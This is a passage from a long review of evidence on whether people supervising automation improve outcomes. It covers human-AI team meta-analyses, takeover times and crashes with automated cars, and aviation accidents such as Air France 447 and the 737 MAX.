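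Results varied widely between experiments, and the tasks researchers chose to study may not resemble ordinary work. The averages also don't mean that an organisation should always remove the person. Where the law requires a human decision, the useful comparison is between teams and people working alone, and the teams did clearly better.

### Newer experiments with generative AI

Language models have improved greatly since mid-2023. *Confirmation bias* notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, which might suggest that the loss was disappearing.

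A larger review of more recent studies, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI and extract their results. By late October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. On average, teams did better than people alone (g = +0.53) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this loss to −0.20.

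Only 171 of the results included AI working alone, so the estimate of the loss comes from a small and possibly unrepresentative part of the research. The review also included only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so it provides little evidence about the newest models. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand. A second AI system, from a different company, checked the numbers extracted from another 30 papers and found no errors.

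Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. The earlier review included only three experiments with a fixed division of this kind, too few to support a conclusion. The newer result is more informative, but it doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, since tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways.

A team can also do better when the person and the machine talk. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People working alone got 55.5% right, while OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71%. People who could talk to GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone, and about 24 percentage points better than they had done alone. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that got 39% right alone, still raised people's accuracy by about 16 percentage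 points.

People also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone. The limit min(Ω, R) applies only to choosing between finished answers. In a conversation, a person can also ask for a missing fact, notice a faulty step or try a different approach, much as Bowman and colleagues' participants did.

Participants always answered alone before using the AI, so practice or tiredness might have affected the comparison. Riedl and Weidmann checked for this with a second group and found that, if anything, this order had made the benefit look slightly too small. A more serious limitation is that GPT-4o is far behind current models. A person who can help a model that gets 71% of such questions right may have little to offer one that gets almost all of them right.

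### Explanations and the choice between answers

If people choose badly between their own answer and the machine's, the machine could explain its reasoning to help them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that earlier studies in favour of explanations had used AI much more accurate than people. In one, people working alone correctly detected 51.1% of deceptive reviews, and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone got 87% right. Any change that made people agree with the AI more often would have looked like an improvement.

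The researchers therefore chose questions on which people and AI were about equally accurate. In their main experiments, 1,626 people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw the words that had influenced the AI most or, for the logic questions, a written argument.

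Every group did better on average than either people or AI alone. But explanations added no significant improvement to simply showing the AI's confidence. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so they reduced both v and u in the formula. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the alternative answer when the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve the results either.

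Riedl and Weidmann later reanalysed these data and found that the teams had achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain that perfect selection would have given. People with the AI's advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong, and the average gain came from questions it got right. When they allowed for the particular choice of questions, the teams' advantage over the better of the person and the AI still held for the reviews, but not for the logic questions.

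The average may matter to someone buying an AI system, but a safety supervisor's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, and the advice made people perform worse when the machine was wrong.

### Breast screening and diagnosis in 2026

Two medical studies from 2026 leave open whether a person and a machine together beat the better of the two. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI helped radiologists find more cancers. In a diagnosis study that Microsoft published in October, an AI system working alone far outscored physicians. The results seem to conflict because the studies made different comparisons.

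In Sweden, the AI sorted the scans, sending only those with a high risk to two radiologists, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. It also marked suspicious areas for them to look at. Gommers and colleagues report these results for the two groups:

| | AI and radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
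| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. This is strong evidence that hospitals can improve on their existing practice with AI, because it comes from a large randomised trial that measured real cancers.

The benefit for patients is less certain than the first row suggests. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 without it. But the number found between screenings fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have come to light before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, especially since most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

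No group in the trial had its scans read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the AI would have done worse than the radiologists it was helping or better than the whole team. It also can't separate the benefit of sorting the scans from the benefit of marking them. Researchers could fill part of this gap by running the AI on stored scans, as *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* did with 257,671 Danish mammograms.

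Microsoft's result, by contrast, shows which side was stronger on those cases, but it compares AI and physicians working separately, so it can't show how well a physician would do with the AI's help. The overall scores also don't show how many of the AI's mistakes the physicians would have corrected. But the AI was so much more accurate that the cases only it got right must greatly outnumber those only the physician got right. A physician who could overrule the AI would therefore have to do so very selectively. Outside such a test, a physician may also examine the patient or know something the AI doesn't, which could make her more useful than her score suggests.

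### Whether the gain disappears as machines improve

A team that chooses between two answers can never beat the machine by more than the machine's own error rate. Suppose that a person is right in 70% of cases, that the machine improves, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Machine's accuracy | Only person right | Only machine right | Harmful cases for each useful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 24% | 1.7 |
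| 90% | 7% | 27% | 3.9 |
| 99% | 0.7% | 29.7% | 42 |

With the best of these machines, the team could gain at most 0.7 percentage points. For the team to gain anything, the selector would have to be more than 42 times as likely to pick the person in a useful case as in a harmful one. This is harder still if the person and the machine tend to find the same cases difficult.

The gain in average accuracy on a fixed task must therefore eventually become very small. People can still have useful work, because organisations also give better machines harder tasks, on which the machines still make mistakes. But such tasks are becoming harder to find. Shi and colleagues, who applied the same test to the supervision of AI, reviewed more than forty sets of test questions. When they rejected a set, the most common reason was that AI already answered nearly all of its questions correctly.

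Average accuracy may also be the wrong measure. One referee of Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 paper, whose report appears in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, objected that people supervise accurate machines mainly to prevent rare but serious errors. The referee wrote that even a 0.1% error rate can cripple a software system, so human supervision could be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve average accuracy. In the published paper, Vaccaro and colleagues agree that it may be right to keep people involved if doing so reduces such errors.

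The selector that scored 78 shows how a team could be less accurate than the machine but much safer. It corrected six of the machine's mistakes and introduced eight new ones. Suppose the six were missed cancers, the eight were false alarms, and a hospital considers a missed cancer ten times as bad as a false alarm. The selector has then prevented harm equivalent to 60 false alarms while adding eight.

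This defence depends on people catching the costly errors, but Skitka's students missed far more of the unannounced events with an aid than without one. An organisation that keeps a supervisor to prevent rare disasters therefore needs to measure how many she prevents, which is difficult because they are rare. It could estimate this without waiting for a disaster by planting errors and counting how many she catches.

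### What would settle the question

A randomised experiment could settle whether a person and a machine together beat the better of the two on a single task. Researchers would randomly assign people to work alone or with the machine, and would also test the machine alone on the same cases. The participants should be people who would do the job in practice, working with their usual time and tools. Before starting, the researchers would decide how much worse one kind of error is than another. The claim that the team is better would hold if it outperformed both the people alone and the machine alone by more than chance could explain. It would fail if the experiment was large enough to rule out a worthwhile gain.

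If only one of the team and the machine is right in 14% of cases, as in the worked example, researchers need about 2,700 cases in such an experiment for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of two percentage points. They need far more to detect a difference in rare errors. Comparing the team with two machines of different kinds would also be useful, since a second machine may be cheaper than a person.

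Testing the broader claim that people will remain useful partners as machines improve requires models of different abilities. Researchers could give the same cases to comparable groups of people, each group working with a different model, from one well below the people's own level to one well above it. If teams still beat the model alone after it had clearly overtaken the people, the case for shared control as a lasting source of accuracy would be much stronger. If the advantage vanished at about that point, even when people and models divided the work and discussed the cases, supporters of shared control would have to argue that it prevents rare errors, or defend it on grounds other than accuracy, such as who should be responsible for the decision.

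## Whether drivers can take back control in time

A driver who supervises an automated car has to catch its rare mistakes at speed. At 120 km/h, the car covers 33 metres every second.

### Levels of driving automation

SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, divides driving automation into six levels:

| Level | What the car does | What the driver does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, warns or brakes in an emergency | Drives |
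| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road throughout and steps in when necessary |
| 3 | Drives itself in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | Drives itself within set limits, such as one city, and can stop safely without help | Nothing within those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

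Level 2 and Level 3 systems both rely on the driver to take over when there is a problem. At Level 2, the driver has to notice the problem, because the car may give no warning. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems, even though BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. At Level 3, the car has to detect the problem and signal the driver to take over. Mercedes-Benz began selling a Level 3 system in Germany in 2022. In March 2026, Newsday reported that no fully autonomous vehicles were on sale to the American public.

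### The steps of a takeover

Suppose that roadworks have covered the lane markings ahead of a Level 3 car while its driver is reading a message on her phone. The car sounds an alarm. To take over safely, she has to:

- notice the alarm and look up
- put down the phone and move her hands to the wheel and her foot to the pedals
- understand the traffic around her and what the car can't handle
- decide whether to brake or steer
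- do it, and bring the car under steady control

Some of the steps in taking back control overlap. Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the request to take over, or from the hazard's appearance if there is no request, to the driver's first action. In many experiments, this time ends when the driver has turned the wheel by two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way. A driver could therefore record a short time by braking hard before she understood the scene. The measure also leaves out the time she needs to steady the car afterwards.

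### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The mean was 2.72 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels 91 metres. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, or 23 to 660 metres at the same speed. In the slowest case, drivers had a 60-second countdown and little reason to hurry.

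Many of the studies compared two conditions directly. These are the average differences:

| Condition | Change in takeover time | Change in distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Long warning instead of a short one | +1.35 s | +45 m |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | +44 m |
| Eyes closed before the takeover | +1.19 s | +40 m |
| Looking at something without holding it | +0.29 s | +10 m |
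| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | −33 m |
| Alarm with sound instead of only a visual signal | −1.41 s | −47 m |

The figures for closed eyes and alarms with sound are less certain because each comes from five or fewer studies. Drivers with more time often check their mirrors or adjust their seats before they act, which is sensible, so the effect of a long warning does not mean that warnings make drivers worse. Some drivers in urgent situations responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

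The effect of practice suggests that experiments overstate how well drivers take back control. In 92 of the 129 studies, each participant took part in more than one condition, so many had recently practised a takeover. An owner whose car has not required a takeover in months lacks that practice. Nearly all the studies also used simulators, where drivers face no real danger and may have less reason to hurry.

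Average takeover times are a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded, since they have no takeover time. Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot show how likely a crash is or how much warning would be safe.

### How much warning is enough

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles to see how much warning drivers need. The experiments they compared led to recommendations of between 5 and 15 seconds. Researchers often use seven seconds for a distracted driver, but researchers in two of the reviewed studies doubted that this was enough. For the recommendations that could be compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to act and had another 6.00 seconds to deal with the hazard.

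A warning can come too early. If the alarm sounds long before the driver can see a reason for it, she may think it is false and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that cars should predict how long each driver will need to take over, using signs such as where her eyes and hands are, and add a safety margin. Such a car would warn a driver with a phone in her hand earlier than one who was watching the road. Researchers still have to show that cars can make these predictions reliably.

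*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), from the United Nations body UNECE, whose vehicle rules many countries apply, sets a minimum takeover time for automated lane keeping, a form of Level 3 driving. After asking the driver to take over, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds before it starts to stop by itself, but it can stop sooner after a severe failure. The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but a 2022 amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, raised the limit to 130 km/h.

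| Time | Seconds | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover in Zhang and colleagues' review | 2.72 | 91 m |
| Shortest recommended warning | 5 | 167 m |
| Common warning in experiments | 7 | 233 m |
| Average takeover and margin in Liang and colleagues' review | 8.65 | 288 m |
| UN minimum before the car starts to stop | 10 | 333 m |
| Longest recommended warning | 15 | 500 m |

Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time, but some drivers may need longer. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds (standard deviation 1.84). If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 8% of them would take more than seven seconds and about 1% more than ten. The situation was not urgent, so they might have been quicker in an emergency. But even a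 1% failure rate would be far too high if the car could not stop safely by itself.

UNECE also requires the car to switch off films and other entertainment on its own screens as soon as it asks the driver to take over. This does not affect a phone in the driver's hand. In Zhang and colleagues' review, holding a phone slowed takeovers much more than looking at something without holding it.

### A death in Tempe

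On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own automated driving system. An operator sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

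| Seconds before impact | System | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Changes the classification repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
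| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency, but holds back from braking for one second and gives no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when the operator steers | Takes the wheel |

Each time the system changed the classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. Uber's system also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking. When Volvo simulated the crash with that braking on, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

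The operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards where she had put her phone. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had warned her that it was switching off, and she had taken control within three seconds. She could respond when alerted, but this time the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact.

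At the car's speed, a driver who took over in the average 2.72 seconds and then braked hard would have needed about 75 metres to stop. The car was nearly 110 metres away when it first detected the pedestrian, but just over 20 metres away when it recognised the emergency. An alert at that point would have been too late for most drivers. An alert when the system first had trouble identifying the object might have saved the pedestrian, though warning the operator about every uncertain object would produce many false alarms.

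The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and failure to prevent them from becoming complacent. Uber had given the operator the kind of monitoring task Bainbridge warned about in 1983, and had made her the main protection against mistakes it expected an experimental system to make.

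### Crashes with Autopilot

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined the same problem in cars on sale to the public. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot was allegedly in use. Staff set aside some because Autopilot was not fully engaged, another vehicle was at fault or there was too little information. In 211 of the crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes killed a total of 14 people.

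For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard:

| Time for which the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond, nearly twice the average takeover time. In 82% of the 135 crashes for which investigators had data on drivers' responses, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Most of these drivers probably did not notice the hazard in time, rather than noticing it and reacting slowly.

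Takeover experiments provide little evidence about this kind of failure. A Level 2 driver may have to notice the danger herself, but only 34 of the 520 average takeover times in Zhang and colleagues' review came from takeovers without a request. The rest measured how quickly people responded after the car signalled them to take over.

In another 111 crashes, the driver appeared to have accidentally switched off the automatic steering by moving the wheel, while the car continued to control its speed. Most of the crashes of this kind that investigators studied in detail happened within five seconds of the steering switching off. NHTSA found that the other Level 2 systems it tested let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed helping. Autopilot resisted the driver's movement and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving at all.

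The investigation started from crashes, so it doesn't show how often drivers prevented them. It also can't establish whether Autopilot is more or less dangerous than ordinary driving. The automatic crash reports Tesla receives are mostly of crashes that set off airbags or similar protection, and airbags go off in only 18% of crashes reported to the police.

Quartz reported that Tesla recalled more than two million cars in December 2023 to change the software meant to keep drivers attentive. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the changes worked. Cars with the new software had also crashed. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* adds that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Drivers who trust the car too much may be the least likely to opt in to stricter supervision.

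### Later investigations of Tesla

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving, also requires a driver to supervise it. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million cars equipped with it, after 58 reports of traffic violations that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. According to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), six of the crash reports described cars entering a junction on a red light and hitting another vehicle. A driver can easily see a red light, but she may only realise that the car won't stop when it fails to brake.

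NHTSA opened another investigation in June 2026, after a Tesla crashed into a house and killed a resident. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that the driver told sheriff's deputies he was using driver assistance. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described further deaths in NHTSA's records. These records show that the system was reportedly on, but they don't establish that it caused the crash. The public versions are also partly blacked out, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the driver could have taken over.

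### A camera that watches the driver

Carmakers can respond to these crashes by monitoring drivers more closely and warning them earlier. Ford's BlueCruise already uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

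NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains how the monitoring failed. In San Antonio, the driver repeatedly looked at the car's display. The system had a distraction timer, but a brief glance at the road reset it. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired, speeding and probably using her phone. The camera could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone in the same line of sight, so she could have used the phone without getting a warning.

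A better monitor could fix these faults by adding up glances over a longer period and recognising a phone in front of the driver's face. The NTSB called for better detection of distraction, changes to BlueCruise and stronger federal standards. David Shepardson of Reuters reported that Ford promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and pointed out that one driver was impaired by alcohol. NHTSA had opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in 2024.

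Even a perfect eye-tracker would show only where a driver was looking. A driver could watch the road while thinking about something else, or expect the car to brake until it was too late to brake herself. In both BlueCruise crashes, the car ahead had swerved out of the way moments before the collision, so the Ford drivers may have had little time to react even if they were watching the road.

Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that drivers reached a billion miles in autumn 2026 and that Ford now allows hands-free driving while towing. The mileage doesn't show whether BlueCruise prevents more crashes than it causes. NTSB found that NHTSA's crash data for such systems are probably incomplete, and a fair comparison would also need to account for the roads where people use them.

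How early a car can warn its driver depends on how far ahead it can detect a problem. The laser scanner on Uber's 2018 test vehicle had a range of just over 100 metres, and its radar had a range of 180 metres. A car travelling at 120 km/h covers these distances in about 3.0 and 5.4 seconds. With those sensors, it could give ten seconds' notice of a motorway exit on its map, but not of a stopped lorry. Newer sensors can detect objects further away, but a lorry may still be hidden behind another vehicle. A Level 3 car therefore has to brake for sudden hazards itself and ask the driver to take over for problems that leave more time.

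### Removing the takeover

The alternative is to build cars that don't need a driver to take over. Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, chose this approach after employees tested cars that drove themselves on motorways. The employees were supposed to watch the road, but the company saw some napping, putting on make-up or using their phones. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said in 2017 that the company had stopped developing features that relied on a driver to take over in dangerous situations.

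Waymo now runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2025, its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with estimates for human drivers in the same cities and found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious or fatal injuries. This is good evidence that a car with nobody ready to take the wheel can drive more safely than people do on average. But Waymo conducted the study itself, and the data covered only the places and conditions where it operated and too few miles to compare death rates. The study also compared Waymo with ordinary drivers, many of them in older cars, rather than with attentive drivers using good assistance systems.

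Waymo's cars can still get help from people. If a car's software is uncertain how to get past a blocked lane, it can send a question to a remote worker, who answers it or suggests a route. The car, rather than the worker, controls the driving and handles collision avoidance. The car can usually wait for the answer, whereas a driver in a takeover has to understand the scene and act before the car reaches the hazard.

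Remote help can also be slow. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights at about the same time. This created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waiting was much safer than failing to brake for a pedestrian, but a stationary car can still block an ambulance or cause a crash on a fast road.

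Tesla has gone further in removing the driver's role. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026 with cars that have no permanent steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day into how Tesla had certified that the cars met federal safety standards. Removing the controls prevents bad takeovers, but it also means a passenger can't take over if the car fails.

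Closer monitoring can help people in cars that are already on the road, most of whom cannot yet switch to driverless cars. But the crash evidence is strong enough to reject designs that rely mainly on an inattentive driver to protect against sudden hazards. Level 3 is easier to defend, provided that the car can handle emergencies and stop safely if the driver never responds. The more fully a car meets these conditions, the less its safety depends on the driver taking over.

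### Evidence that would decide between the two approaches

Carmakers can change driver-monitoring settings through software updates, so they could randomly assign owners to the current system or a stricter one. They could then compare how often drivers in each group look away, how late they respond to hazards and how often they crash. The case for keeping the driver as a backup would be stronger if stricter monitoring greatly reduced late responses and the effect lasted for months, but weaker if drivers learned to pass the camera's checks without paying attention.

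For Level 3, researchers could invite owners with months of experience to a closed track and give them an unexpected takeover request. They should record how long drivers take to respond, how many don't respond, and whether those who do respond avoid the hazard. They would need to test about 3,000 drivers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a failure that affects one driver in 1,000.

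Driverless-car companies would have to provide complete crash records for independent researchers to check. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below that average, a driverless fleet would need to cover about 250 million miles without a death, or more if any deaths occurred.

The most useful study would compare driverless cars, closely monitored drivers with assistance, and attentive drivers whose cars have only emergency braking, with roads, weather and vehicle age matched across the groups. If driverless cars had fewer serious crashes than both other groups, the case for eliminating driver takeovers would be strong wherever such cars can operate. If drivers with assistance did at least as well, carmakers would have good reason to keep the driver involved.

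## What cockpit automation shows about handing back control

Airline pilots have been taking over from autopilots for much longer than drivers have from automated cars. They also train for it, and at cruising altitude they often have minutes rather than seconds to respond. When they fail, official investigators use the aircraft's recorders to work out why. Their reports describe four problems. Pilots may take over without understanding the situation, or be mistaken about what the automation is doing. The automation may work against them, or a machine and a person may give them conflicting instructions.

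### An autopilot that hid the danger

Dietterich and Horvitz cited China Airlines Flight 006 as an example of the risks of shared autonomy. On 19 February 1985, the Boeing 747 was at 41,000 feet on its way to Los Angeles when an engine on its right wing lost power. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot compensated by turning the control wheel to the left. The proper remedy is to use the rudder, but the autopilot couldn't control it, so it had to turn the wheel further as the aircraft slowed.

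The captain left the autopilot on for 3 minutes and 40 seconds while he concentrated on the falling airspeed. According to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the position of the wheel was the only other clear sign for most of that time that he was losing control, but his hands weren't on the wheel and he didn't normally look at it. By the time he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose by hand, the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees to the right.

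The aircraft dived into cloud. The crew saw the horizon line on their instruments turn vertical and thought the instruments had failed, but the investigators found no evidence of a failure. The captain began to regain control only when he could see the real horizon, at about 11,000 feet. All 274 people on board survived, two with serious injuries.

The NTSB mainly blamed the captain for failing to monitor his instruments and relying too much on the autopilot. His training manual told pilots to disconnect the autopilot after an engine failure, adjust the rudder and then switch it back on. The same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights, and those crews had landed without trouble. But the investigators also found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. If an alert had told the captain that the autopilot was having to turn the wheel further and further,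 he might have acted sooner. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted machines to give people this kind of information before a handoff.

### Air France 447

Unlike the captain of the 747, the crew of Air France Flight 447 did not choose when to take over. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. When the measured speeds disagreed, the computers disconnected the autopilot and switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

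The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, reconstructed what happened next:

| Minutes and seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The autopilot disconnects. One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose. |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds. |
| 0:31 | The left-hand display shows the correct speed again. The aircraft has climbed from 35,000 to about 37,000 feet. |
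| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The copilot adds thrust and raises the nose. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. The stall warning stops within seconds. |
| About 2:12 | The copilot lowers the nose, and the stall warning soon starts again. |
| About 3:42 | Both copilots move their controls at the same time. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the ocean, killing everyone on board. |

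The copilots knew they had lost their airspeed readings but did not start the procedure for that failure. No message clearly showed that the computers had found conflicting speeds. The copilots had no high-altitude practice in either the procedure or flying by hand. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it.

The design of the stall warning may have added to the confusion. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the system rejected its measurements of the wings' angle to the airflow, and the warning stopped. It therefore went silent while the aircraft was deep in a stall and started again after the copilot correctly lowered the nose.

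The BEA criticised both the crew's actions and the assumptions behind their role. The aviation industry had expected pilots to steady the aircraft, diagnose the fault and then find the right procedure. On this flight, the copilot's first movements destabilised the aircraft, which made the fault harder to diagnose, so the first two steps failed together. The industry also knew about the icing problem. Air France had begun fitting its aircraft with a newer type of probe on 30 May, two days before the crash. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had reviewed earlier icing incidents and decided not to make the change compulsory.

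Much of the debate about handing control back to car drivers is about how many seconds of warning they need. The Air France crew had more than four minutes before impact, though the aircraft left its safe limits in less than one minute. More time would have helped them only if they had understood what was wrong.

### Asiana 214 and the throttle that stopped controlling speed

The pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 were wrong about what their automation was doing. On 6 July 2013, their Boeing 777 was too high as it approached San Francisco on a clear day. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* explains that the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode to descend faster, but the aircraft began to climb because he had earlier selected a higher altitude. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD. The autothrottle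 normally adjusts the engines to maintain a chosen speed, but in HOLD it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the mode change.

At 500 feet, the aircraft was at the right speed, but its engines were idling and it was descending much too fast, so the airline's rules required the crew to abandon the landing. At about 200 feet they noticed that the speed had dropped too low, but they didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three of the 307 people on board died.

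The NTSB investigator Roger Cox explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that the automation worked as designed. All three pilots told investigators they believed the autothrottle would maintain the selected speed. According to Informa Markets, the NTSB found that the captain did not check his airspeed for at least 24 seconds, and the instructor beside him did not check it for at least 17. Like many of the students in Skitka's laboratory study, they had the correct information in front of them but relied on the automation.

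The rules the pilots needed to know were complicated. Each pilot has a switch for the flight director, a display that shows how to steer. NTSB slides show that turning both switches off at once would have made the autothrottle control speed again. The pilot flying turned his off, but the other pilot's was on. Some crews routinely turned both off and then on again, but Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this.

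The NTSB named the crew's handling of the approach as the probable cause. Its list of contributing factors included the automation's complexity, Boeing's inadequate description of it, Asiana's training and the crew's fatigue. Better training could have taught the pilots about HOLD, while a simpler design might have removed the need to remember it.

### Software that pushed the nose down

In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the automation acted against pilots who were flying by hand. The aircraft's larger engines could push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

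MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the wings' angle to the oncoming air. That sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, and about 59 degrees higher on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The pilots could reverse each movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds later. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes more than 20 such movements in six minutes on the Lion Air flight. The crew countered most of them but did not fully counter the last few. Shneiderman noted that Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training.

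According to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*, Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within three seconds. The crew of Flight 610 took about eight seconds, as did the crew who flew the same aircraft the previous evening. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), federal guidelines assumed four seconds. The committee also found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the condition "catastrophic".

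Boeing's formal simulator tests also made the problem look easier than it was, because they moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the other effects of a faulty sensor. On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the crew received alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not properly allowed for the effect of so many alerts in its assumptions, and compared the crews' situation to that of the Air France 447 crew.

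These assumptions also affected the design. Because Boeing expected pilots to deal quickly with an MCAS failure, it classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A "major" hazard did not require the most rigorous analysis or a second sensor, so how reliable Boeing thought MCAS had to be depended on how it expected pilots to respond.

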